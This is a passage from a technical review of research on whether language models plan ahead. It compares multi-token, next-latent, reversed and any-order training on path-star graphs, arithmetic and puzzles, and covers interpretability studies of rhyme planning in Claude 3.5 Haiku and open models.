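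Next-token training starts off in the wrong direction. Let $\mu$ be the probability the model gives to the correct node, and let $w(j)$ be the first layer's preference for attending to the token $j$ places back. At the start of training, the expected slopes are

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial w(1)} = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{648}-\frac{1}{100}\right) \approx -0.00085, \qquad \frac{\partial\mu}{\partial w(j)} = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{648}+\frac{2}{800}\right) \approx 0.00040 \quad (j \ge 2).$$

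The token just before the last position is 7, never 8, so attending to it looks unhelpful. The first updates push attention away from it and toward the edge list, which contains 8.

This is a plausible account of how an extra loss can break a hard problem into two easy ones, but the proved case is tiny. The proof assumes the layers are trained in turn, first on the extra head alone and then on the first node alone. It also requires the goal to come just before the start in the prompt, the reverse of the order Bachmann and Nagarajan used. Its negative result covers only the direction of the first updates, so it does not rule out next-token training recovering later. Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned arms one node longer than those in the proof without an extra head.

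The solution is also incomplete. After writing 8, the model in the proof writes 8 again instead of 7, and the gradient that should correct this is almost zero. Since the larger multi-token models wrote whole paths correctly, they must have learned more than this circuit.

### Connecting separate paths

Multi-token training might also help with the weakness that *ALPINE* found in models that memorise one fixed graph. A model that had seen the paths 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5 had no reason to go through 2 on the way from 1 to 5, because no training path to 5 included 2. Zhong and colleagues extend that analysis with a transfer layer, a component that turns scores for the next node into scores for the node after it. Suppose the training data also contain a path from 7 to 5 that runs 7, 8, 3, 4, 5. The extra loss can then supply the missing connection:

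1. From the path 1, 2, 3, the transfer layer learns that 2 leads to 3.
2. At node 7, with target 5, the model has to predict 3 two steps ahead. Raising the score of any node that leads to 3 improves this prediction, and 2 is one of them.
3. Part of the increase goes to the entry that records whether 2 leads to the target 5.
4. At node 1, with target 5, the model now favours 2.

The same update also raises the score for going directly from 7 to 2, although the graph has no such edge. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in a simplified model whose transfer layer they had fixed to the true edges, and found that the benefit outweighed the harm. Correct connections that the model had never observed received an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.63 for observed ones. False edges like the one from 7 to 2 received 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real edges.

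They tested full models on random graphs with 100 nodes and on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. They treated each arrangement as a node and each move as an edge. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the random graphs, the columns show how far the source is from the nearest node that appeared on a training path to the target. For Blocksworld, the columns show the number of training paths of each length.

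| Training | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | Further | Blocksworld, 100 | Blocksworld, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 | 45.6 | 77.9 |
| Two tokens, Meta's separate heads | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 | 42.4 | 76.3 |
| Three tokens, Meta's separate heads | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 76.4 |
| Two tokens, DeepSeek's design | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 | 51.3 | 80.2 |
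| Two tokens, improved transfer layer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 85.7 |

When the model predicted two tokens, separate heads improved accuracy on pairs two or more steps from such a node but slightly reduced it on the other pairs and on Blocksworld. The design used by DeepSeek, which predicts the extra tokens in sequence and passes the hidden state from one prediction to the next, did better than next-token training in every column, though only slightly in the "Further" column. It is hard to credit multi-token training in general for these gains, since the results depend on how the extra predictions are built.

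The last row uses a six-layer transformer as the transfer layer and adds next-token injection, which also gives the transfer layer the true next token. This works well on a memorised graph, but it might undo the benefit on path-stars. If the component predicting 2 receives 8 and can access the edge list, it could again rely on the edge 8-2 alone. Zhong and colleagues used memorised graphs, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

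### Predicting future states

Separate heads also treat the coming tokens as independent. Suppose a line could end equally well in "a rabbit" or "his habit". One head gives "a" and "his" a probability of one half each, and the next does the same for "rabbit" and "habit". Together they can therefore produce "a habit", which is neither ending. Joint prediction (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) instead models the coming tokens together and forces information about the future through a bottleneck in the model's representation.

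The results for planning are mixed. In the Countdown experiments of *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, joint prediction reached 55.0% with eight extra tokens, slightly below separate heads. Neither method solved all three path-star graphs tested. Ahn and colleagues reported different path-star results, which the later paper attributes to their easier setup, with 50 labels instead of 100 and new graphs at every step. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against joint prediction, because the method's three inventors also co-wrote the later paper.

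That paper's own proposal is next-latent prediction, which trains the model to predict its next hidden state. Let $h_t$ be the final hidden state after token $t$. A small added network $g$ receives this state and the true next token $x_{t+1}$, and produces a prediction of the next state:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Training adds a penalty for the distance between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the actual $h_{t+1}$, and another for differences between the token probabilities that the two states imply. To predict further ahead, $g$ can take its own prediction and the next true token as input. Training also keeps the ordinary next-token loss, and the model can generate text without $g$.

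This design probably discourages the cheat even though $g$ receives the true next token, because $g$ has no attention and can't consult the edge list. In the path-star example, $g$ receives the state after 4 and the true node 8, and has to produce a state from which the model can predict 2. The state after 4 must therefore already contain the fact that 2 follows 8. It could hold this information for every arm, but holding only the arm that leads to the goal takes less room. This is an inference from the design, and the researchers didn't test it.

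They do prove a more general result. If the model predicts every next token perfectly and $g$ predicts every next state perfectly, then $h_t$ and the added network are enough to generate the rest of the text. So $h_t$ must be what they call a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the earlier text that matters for what follows. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because attention lets the model look back at earlier tokens whenever it needs them.

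Next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of problems on all three path-star graphs: one with two arms of nine nodes, one with five arms of four, and one with seven arms of six. The researchers used the original fixed set of 200,000 examples and five random seeds. The belief state transformer, an earlier method that also trains on text in reverse, began to fail on the graph with seven arms. On Countdown, next-latent prediction with a horizon of one step scored 54.8%, against 39.2% for separate heads with one extra token. With a horizon of eight, the scores were closer, at 58.7% and 57.3%.

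The errors on Countdown look like failures of foresight. Most of the false equations were final equations, in which a model that could no longer reach the target wrote it as the answer anyway. With a horizon of one step, next-latent prediction produced a valid final equation in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the next best method.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes latent lookahead, which changes how the model generates text as well as how it is trained. Before it writes a difficult token, the model feeds its hidden state back in as if it were a new token, and repeats this a set number of times. Training matches each of these latent tokens to one of the true future tokens. All the latent tokens can attend to one another, so a later one can change an earlier one. The model then writes only the next token.

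A small Sudoku shows why this could help. The first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row allows only 3. A model that has worked out the later cell can rule out 3 for the first cell and fill in 1. The table compares latent lookahead with next-token training and with pause tokens, which give the model the same number of extra positions but don't train most of them to predict anything. All the models have two layers and learned each task from scratch.

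| Task | Next-token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (which of two nodes can be reached) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The maze result is weaker evidence than the Sudoku results, because the test set had only about 200 mazes and the gap between the first and last columns amounts to about six mazes. Greater depth did not explain the gain on the small Sudoku puzzles, since a next-token model with 32 layers reached only 80%. Using separate heads also beat next-token training, but the benefit levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew, while latent lookahead kept improving.

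Latent lookahead takes a lot of compute to train, because each latent token needs its own pass through the model. Its benefits also haven't yet carried over to pretrained models. When Noci and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed and, overall, about the same as with ordinary training. They report that the models seemed to have difficulty learning the lookahead.

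### Use in large models

Developers of large models have adopted multi-token prediction partly because it can speed up generation, a benefit unrelated to planning. In self-speculative decoding, the extra heads draft several tokens at once, and the model then checks the whole draft in a single pass and keeps the part that matches its own next-token predictions.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* cites a 2024 report by Gloeckle and colleagues that multi-token training improved speed as well as results in mathematics and programming. It lists DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (2025) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) among the models trained this way. Strong results from these models don't show that the extra predictions improved their planning, because the models differ from their rivals in many other ways.

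A controlled comparison at a smaller scale, from research on next-latent prediction, is more informative. The models all had 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, and differed only in their training objective. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over eight standard benchmarks, and speed is relative to ordinary generation.

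| Objective | Perplexity | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 10.52 | 58.8% | 1 |
| Separate heads, two extra tokens | 11.00 | 58.7% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Joint prediction, two extra tokens | 11.18 | 58.6% | 1.9 |
| Next-latent, two steps | 10.88 | 59.2% | 2.4–3.3 |

The gain in speed is clear, but accuracy hardly changes. The researchers describe next-latent prediction's advantage as modest and inconsistent across tasks, and note that Gloeckle and colleagues also found no significant gain on multiple-choice questions. These benchmarks also don't specifically test planning, so a real improvement in foresight might not show up in them. The improvements in mathematics and programming are more suggestive of planning, but a model could improve at either for other reasons.

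### Costs and shortcuts

The table also shows that every objective that looks further ahead made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. For separate heads with two extra tokens, the loss rose by about 0.045 per token. The same researchers found a clearer effect on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, when they froze the trained models and used probes to predict tokens from 1 to 20 places ahead. Hidden states from separate heads and joint prediction were significantly worse for predicting the next token than those from next-token training, and they became much less informative as the distance grew. Next-latent prediction did not make next-token predictions worse in this test, and it did best at long range.

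One likely reason is that several predictions have to share the same hidden state. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on memorised graphs with 300 nodes, two-token training did worse than next-token training when the hidden state had 120 dimensions (50.1% against 56.2%), but slightly better when it had 320 (57.5% against 55.9%). These scores are for pairs whose source was two steps from the nearest node seen on a training path to the target. The extra predictions may therefore harm larger models less.

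Training on extra predictions can also strengthen moves that aren't allowed because they lead to the right place. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, illustrate this with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model at A has to predict E two steps ahead. Since both C and D lead to E, the loss strengthens the moves from A to both C and D, although A and D aren't connected.

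The effect appeared in trained transformers but was small. On a random graph, the probability of a particular illegal shortcut rose from 0.000027 with next-token training to 0.000104 with four-token training, and the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. Training the extra predictions to match the model's actual future hidden states, much as next-latent prediction does, reversed about half of that fall. On real taxi routes in Manhattan, four-token training did not reduce the share of valid routes (99.7%, against 99.3% with next-token training), and the model handled forced detours about as well. But it was worse at telling apart situations that allow different moves. When a model treated a continuation as possible in only one of two situations, this distinction matched the street map 29.8% of the time with four-token training, compared with 35.7% with next-token training.

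The fixed number of heads is another limit. If the goal lies beyond the last predicted token, no head at the start of the path is trained to predict the goal or the nodes just before it, and the target closest to the goal may still take many steps to work out. In the path-star comparison with next-latent prediction, separate heads had a horizon long enough to reach the goal but still didn't solve every graph. A longer horizon also takes more compute to train and can reduce accuracy, as happened on 3-SAT when the model predicted four tokens instead of three.

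### Whether the gains are gains in planning

Frydenlund's objection to using the path-star task to test planning methods applies especially here, because the second head helps by giving the model a target that takes one less lookup to find than the first node. Good results on binary trees, 3-SAT and Sudoku broaden the case for training on several future tokens, because those tasks don't share the path-star's unusual structure. But each model in these tests still learned one kind of short puzzle from many examples.

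High accuracy also doesn't show whether a model compares alternatives before committing to one. Noci and colleagues offer some evidence on this from latent lookahead. In 4 × 4 Sudoku, some latent tokens kept their probability split between two or more digits, and the first latent token shifted toward the correct digit as the model added steps. A model comparing candidates would produce this pattern, but so would one that was merely uncertain at first and became more confident with extra computation. Changing a later latent token and checking whether the first digit changes with it would help distinguish the two.

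## Training in reverse or in many orders

Multi-token training keeps the text in its original order but has the model predict further ahead. Other methods change which tokens the model has already seen when it makes each prediction. The simplest method is to reverse the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this by having models write paths through path-star graphs from the goal back to the start. Researchers had already reversed answers in arithmetic.

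### Addition from right to left

People add 458 and 547 on paper from the right, because each column may pass a carry to the next:

| Column | Sum | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 7 = 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 1 | 1 | – |

A model that writes 1005 from left to right has to begin with the 1. The hundreds digits add up to 9, and so do the tens digits, so each of these columns produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. The model therefore has to work through all three columns before it writes anything. If the 8 were a 2, the answer would be 0999, with every digit different.

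In reverse, the target is 5, 0, 0, 1. The model can compute the 5 from the units column alone. The next digit depends on the tens column and the carry from the units column. The model can recover that carry from the digit it just wrote, because a column produces a carry whenever its two digits add up to more than the digit written. Here 8 + 7 is more than 5, so there is a carry. The remaining columns work the same way, so no digit depends on one that comes later.

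Bachmann and Nagarajan cite two 2023 studies, by Lee and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, as finding that models learn addition from far fewer examples when the answer's digits are reversed. In an appendix, they compared three ways of training a small transformer on three-digit sums. It learned fastest with reversed answers, slightly more slowly with teacherless training, and slowest with ordinary training. The teacherless result is more informative here because that method keeps the digits in their usual order and only hides the true earlier digits. If hiding them speeds up learning, the model was probably using them as a shortcut in ordinary training.

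They found this cheat harder to pin down than the one in the path-star task. They suggest that the first digits of an answer give hints about the rest. When two single digits add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the answer is 0 in 9 cases out of 45, compared with only 1 case out of 55 when they add up to less than 10. Longer sums can reveal more. In 458 + 547, the first two digits of the answer, 1 and 0, show that the tens column produced a carry, since 4 + 5 alone would have given 9. The tens digits also add up to 9, so that column must itself have received a carry, and its digit must be 0. A model that receives the true first two digits can therefore write the tens digit without adding 8 and 7.

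Addition is still a milder case than the path-star task, probably because it seldom requires much lookahead. The hundreds digits alone determine the first digit of the answer unless they add up to 9, which happens in only one random sum in ten. Only one sum in a hundred also requires the units column. Ordinary training on addition therefore includes many easy versions of the problem, whereas every path-star example requires the full trace.

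As in the path-star task, reversed training shows that a model can learn the steps, but only in an order chosen by someone who already knew the method. That works for addition, because a program can flip the digits afterwards, but it is a problem when nobody knows the helpful order in advance or when different parts of a text need different orders.

### Predicting hidden tokens from visible ones

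By the chain rule, multiplying the conditional probabilities of a text's tokens in any order gives the probability of the whole text. A text of four tokens has 24 possible orders. A model trained on one order can still do badly on another. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, use this to explain the "reversal curse". A model trained only on sentences that name Paris before France can learn to say which country has Paris as its capital, but it can't answer when asked for the capital of France.

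Their remedy is to train on every order at once. For each text they pick a fraction between 0 and 1 at random, hide that share of the tokens, and train the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. With suitable weights, this is equivalent to averaging the chain-rule loss over all orders $\sigma$ of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{any}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \mathrm{LM}_\theta\bigl(r_{\sigma(t)};\, r_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, r_{\sigma(t-1)}\bigr)\right].$$

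It is also the training loss of one type of diffusion language model, which learns to restore a text from blanks.

In the earlier example, the path is 4, 8, 2, 7, and the question gives the goal, 7. When 8 is hidden and 2 is visible, the model can find 8 with one lookup, from the edge that ends in 2. When both are hidden, it needs two lookups, starting from 7. Half of all orders reveal 2 before 8, so the two cases are equally common. Random hiding therefore supplies the smaller problems that Frydenlund considers essential. It also often hides the previous node, which the Clever Hans cheat relies on.

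Kitouni and colleagues tested this on path-star graphs where choosing an arm at random scores 50%. Models scored 50% with next-token training, 49% when reversed copies were added, and 100% with the any-order objective. The any-order model wrote its answers from left to right, so it had to choose the first node before writing the others. Its score is therefore evidence of lookahead, unlike results from reversed training. The any-order model had a different architecture, but the researchers report consistent results when they used that architecture for all the objectives.

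The reversed copies failed even though models trained only on reversed paths do very well, probably because the two experiments reversed different parts of the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed only the path, so the model could still read the edge list before writing the path. Kitouni and colleagues describe reversing whole sequences. If that included the prompt, the path came before the edge list, and the model had to predict the path without having seen the edges.

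Reversing every token also fails on facts. Suppose a two-token name, A B, goes with a two-token value, C D. The reversed copy reads D, C, B, A, so it teaches the model to write B after the value and A after B. To answer a question that asks for the name, the model must write A first, which it has never learned to do from the value alone. On a synthetic task with such questions, adding reversed copies left accuracy at 0%, while the any-order objective reached 100%. Reversal solved the task only when it kept the tokens within each name and value in their original order, which requires someone to mark the names and values in the training data first.

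### Encoding a text from both ends

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, train a model in both directions but generate text in only one. The model has two encoders. The forward encoder $F$ turns the beginning of a text into a hidden state, and the backward encoder $B$ does the same for the end. Two output heads receive both states. One predicts the token just after the beginning, and the other predicts the token just before the end. For a beginning that stops at position $i$ and an end that starts at position $j$, the loss is

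$$-\log T_{\text{next}}\bigl(r_{i+1};\, F(r_{\le i}),\, B(r_{\ge j})\bigr) \;-\; \log T_{\text{prev}}\bigl(r_{j-1};\, F(r_{\le i}),\, B(r_{\ge j})\bigr).$$

Training averages this over all pairs of beginnings and ends with at least one token between them. A text of 256 tokens has 32,896 such pairs. To generate text, the model leaves the end empty and writes from left to right as usual.

In the path-star example, suppose the beginning runs up to node 4 and the end is just 7. The second head has to predict 2 from the two hidden states alone, without access to the edge list, so the forward state must already contain the fact that 2 comes before 7. When the end is 2, 7, the head has to predict 8, so the same forward state must also contain the fact that 8 comes before 2. Once the forward state contains these facts, choosing 8 with no end given is easy.

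Hu and colleagues also give a new argument for why ordinary training gets stuck. They show that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the first node is at least as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. They turn each string into a graph with two arms that run side by side. At each step, a 0 keeps the arms on their own sides and a 1 makes them cross. The path to the goal starts on the goal's side if the number of crossings is even, and on the other side otherwise. Changing any single bit changes the first node, so knowing most of the crossings doesn't help predict it. Gradient-based training is known to be bad at learning parity for long strings. The second head avoids the problem because it provides a separate target for each step of the path.

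Hu and colleagues tested graphs with two arms of four nodes, five arms of four, and two arms of 19, counting only nodes after the start. The belief state transformer solved all three. Next-token training did no better than chance, and teacherless training solved only the first. No model in the 2024 experiments had solved the graph with arms of 19 nodes without reversing the path. But Hu and colleagues made the task easier by using 50 possible labels instead of 100 and 8 million examples instead of 200,000. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* returned to the original setup and found that the belief state transformer still solved the graphs with two and five arms, but did not reliably solve the one with seven. On Countdown, it solved 42.3% of problems, about nine percentage points more than next-token training.

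When Hu and colleagues removed either the second head or the backward encoder, accuracy fell back to chance. Their comparison with fill-in-the-middle training helps explain why. In that method, a single forward model receives the end of the text, then the beginning, and learns to write what goes between. It has the same information as the belief state transformer but did poorly on these graphs. So showing a model the later nodes isn't enough. The belief state transformer also has to compress the beginning into a state from which it can predict those nodes.

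Results from probing the hidden states fit this account. On the smallest graph, a probe could read every future node from the belief state transformer's state, but not from a next-token model's state. Nodes near the goal became readable earlier in training than nodes near the start, and GPT-2 Large learned them in the same order under teacherless training. The states also contained more information about the graph as a whole, so the model may store more than the one arm it needs.

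### Putting future tokens into the training text

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) edits the training data without changing the architecture. Its method, Trelawney, copies some tokens from later in a text and inserts them at an earlier point, between two special markers. For the path 4, 8, 2, 7, an edited example might read 4, (2), 8, 2, 7, with parentheses standing for the markers. The model is trained on the edited text with the ordinary next-token loss, except that it isn't penalised for failing to predict the opening marker. Half of the training examples are unedited.

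The insertion splits the hard step in two. After 4, the model has to predict the inserted 2, which takes one lookup back from the goal. It then has to predict 8, which takes one lookup back from 2. The researchers never insert the first node, because the model could then copy it.

At test time, the model can generate without an insertion, or it can receive the opening marker and write its own insertion first. The table shows the percentage of paths that models got right without insertions, after fine-tuning on 200,000 examples.

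| Model | Training | 2 arms of 4 nodes | 5 arms of 4 | 20 arms of 4 | 2 arms of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Next-token | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| | With insertions | 100 | 100 | 87.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Next-token | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| | With insertions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Next-token | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| | With insertions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
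| Mamba, 1.5 billion | Next-token | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| | With insertions | 100 | 99.8 | 4.9 | 50 |

These models write the first node straight after the start, so their successes require the same internal lookahead as the original task. Mamba's results are especially useful because, in the 2024 experiments, a smaller Mamba model learned the path only when trained in reverse. The largest Llama model, however, solved the two smallest graphs without insertions, so its success on those graphs can't be credited to the method.

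On the graph with arms of nine nodes, the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance in ordinary generation. When it wrote its own insertion first, accuracy rose to 91%. But by then the model had written part of the path before choosing the first node, so the result is weaker evidence about what it can work out internally.

Trelawney still relies on a designer to decide that the insertion belongs right after the start node. What is inserted seems to matter less. Thankaraj and colleagues also trained models to find the strongly connected components of a graph, the groups of nodes that can all reach one another, by writing out each step of a standard algorithm. On graphs of size 15, models trained with next-token prediction got 27% of the answers right. Inserting the first later step at which something changed raised this to 31%, and inserting a randomly chosen later step raised it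 to 47.6%, both with ordinary generation.

### Is there a better order for ordinary text?

Addition and path-star graphs each have a direction in which every step is easy, but ordinary text probably doesn't. A model that writes "an accountant" in reverse produces the noun first, so choosing the article no longer requires lookahead. But in "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model would now write "it" before "carrot", so choosing "it" rather than "them" would require lookahead to the singular noun.

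*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) compared forward and backward prediction on natural language. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, models can learn to predict text backwards but are generally slightly worse at it. The chain rule implies that a perfect predictor would have the same total loss in both directions, so the gap must come from how well models learn or compute each direction. The original belief state transformer showed a similar gap on TinyStories, with a loss of 1.013 for the next token and 1.110 for the previous one.

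More flexible orders have also had trouble with ordinary text. Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Welleck and colleagues that generated sentences in binary-tree order and struggled to outperform left-to-right models at tasks such as translation and sentence completion.

Kitouni and colleagues tested their any-order objective on facts from Wikipedia. After training on a passage that names the financier Agostino Magliani and then his birthplace, Laurino, a model might be asked the forward question "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" or the backward question "Who was born in Laurino?" A model with about 100 million parameters answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly with the any-order objective, against 4.3% with next-token training. For forward questions, the figures were 11% and 14%. The any-order model also learned slowly, and its accuracy was still rising after 300,000 training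 steps. The researchers attribute the slow learning to the difficulty of the objective, since guessing the last word of a novel from a few scattered words is much harder than guessing the next word. They suggest starting with next-token prediction and moving gradually to harder orders.

The belief state transformer has a different drawback. On TinyStories, the original version trained at about a fifteenth of the speed of an ordinary transformer and predicted the next token less well, with a loss of 1.013 against 0.929. A revised version uses one encoder for both directions, samples 2% of the pairs and puts most of the weight on next-token prediction. It matched the ordinary transformer's loss but trained at about a quarter of the speed. All the path-star results in the 2024 paper come from the original version, so they don't show whether the revised version can still look ahead. The next-latent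 prediction paper left the belief state transformer out of its 1.3-billion-parameter comparison because it took too much compute.

A story-writing test gives some evidence of a benefit from the belief state transformer. Hu and colleagues gave it and a fill-in-the-middle model the beginning and end of 100 stories and had GPT-4 compare the middles they wrote. GPT-4 preferred the belief state transformer's version 64% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 74%). Part of this advantage came from how the model searched among candidate stories, because its results dropped when it used the other model's search method. The test also supplied the ending, so it measured how well the model wrote toward a given goal, not whether it would have chosen one.

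Thankaraj and colleagues tested both situations. They took stories, inserted instructions such as "I want the 3rd sentence from here to be" followed by the actual sentence, and fine-tuned a model on the result. When they specified a later sentence, GPT-4 preferred this model's stories in 77% of comparisons, against 17% for an ordinary model that had seen examples of the task in its prompt. When they specified nothing, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary model slightly more often, by 45% to 40%, a difference small enough to be chance. The insertions made the model better at reaching an ending that somebody else chose, but the stories it wrote without instructions were no better.

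## Do trained language models choose a later word before writing toward it?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models, as it completed the couplet about the carrot. Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers had guessed that the model would write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

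### Writing toward "rabbit"

The researchers found these features by training a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the model's computation. Only a few of its features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. Researchers can label a feature "rabbit", strengthen or weaken it, and see what the model writes.

Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model end on "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model also changed the words before the rhyme, dropping a comparison with something starving because it suits a rabbit but not a habit. The same kind of intervention elsewhere in the text had no effect.

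The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. A couplet about moonlight, for example, went on to describe a green meadow. This figure measures how well the model writes toward a word it is given, not how often it chooses one itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning a word.

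For the poems where the interventions worked, this is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning. But a transcoder doesn't explain why attention moves from one part of a text to another, and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence comes from a small number of examples and a closed model, so nobody outside the company can reproduce it. Later studies have used open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

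### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. Instead of training transcoders, they used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden state. To steer a line from an "-ick" rhyme to an "-ain" rhyme, they ran the model on 85 first lines of each kind and averaged its hidden states at one position. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

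$$s = 1.5\,\bigl(\bar{x}_{\text{-ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ick}}\bigr).$$

They then added this vector at a single token of a new first line and let the model write the second line as usual. In one example, the first line ended in "brick". Without steering, the model wrote about a house enduring "every trick", but with steering the house endured "sun and rain".

Across 20 pairs of rhymes, steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. The clearest exceptions were two small models that rhymed poorly even without steering. Steering at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its candidate words, strongly affected only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

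Ma and Rui obtained similar results but drew almost the opposite conclusion. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their main method was activation patching, which replaces a model's hidden state with one the same model computed for another prompt. One pair of prompts had first lines ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". If the researchers copy a state from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and the model then rhymes with "fear", the copied state must have influenced the rhyme.

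The table shows how often the rhyme switched when the states in every layer at one position were replaced. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples per pair, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Swapped at the last word | Swapped at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
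| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the state in one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. The effect at the line break began to rise at the same depth and reached 63% in layer 33 (confidence interval 48% to 78%).

They traced this handover to five attention heads. They changed only the last word's state, recorded what the five heads then sent to the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state in the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

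### Why the position matters

The two studies largely agree about which interventions work. They disagree about whether an effect at the last word is evidence of planning.

Replacing the state of "fright" with that of "fear" in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a first line that ends in "fear". The model should then rhyme with "fear" whether it chooses the rhyming word immediately or looks back at the first line just before the rhyme is due. If this replacement or steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, that shows that the model gets the rhyme from that word, but not when it chooses the rhyming word.

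The line break has no sound, so if changing the model's state at that point changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. But that information could be only a sound. Gemma 3 27B might store the ending of "fear" at the line break and choose between "near" and "appear" much later. The main measurements in both studies count any word with the right sound, whereas the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented particular words. A negative result at the line break doesn't prove that a model improvises, because it could choose its rhyme early and store that choice at the last word of the first line.

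The difference between steering and patching seems to matter less. Steering adds an enlarged average, which could push a hidden state outside its normal range, while patching inserts a state that the model computed. But when Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering vectors, they found the same pattern in the largest model of each family. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break in the best layers produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time.

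A third view explains an apparent replication of the Claude result. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one four-line poem, the third line ended in "about", and the fourth lacked only its rhyming word. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected "around" at each token position in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the injection was at the prompt's final token, which raised it to 0.457. The effect was largest at that final token in 70% of 136 combinations of prompts and injected words.

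But the model predicts the rhyme itself from the final token, so no words remain to lead up to it. An improvising model would do the same. In a correction added in July 2026, Jacopin acknowledges that the site differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports that further experiments found no causal effect at the line break in these models. The paper still describes an "early" commitment, but this means early in the network's layers, not early in the poem.

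Jacopin also found that six methods without transcoders failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including one much like the steering that Maar and colleagues used successfully. This may again be partly because Jacopin applied that method at the end of the prompt, while Maar and colleagues applied theirs at the end of the previous line.

### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

A model might store a rhyme early without it affecting the rest of the line. To test for this, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to complete the rest. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word unusually often, the line itself must favour that rhyme, because the first line, with its rhyme word "brick", has been removed.

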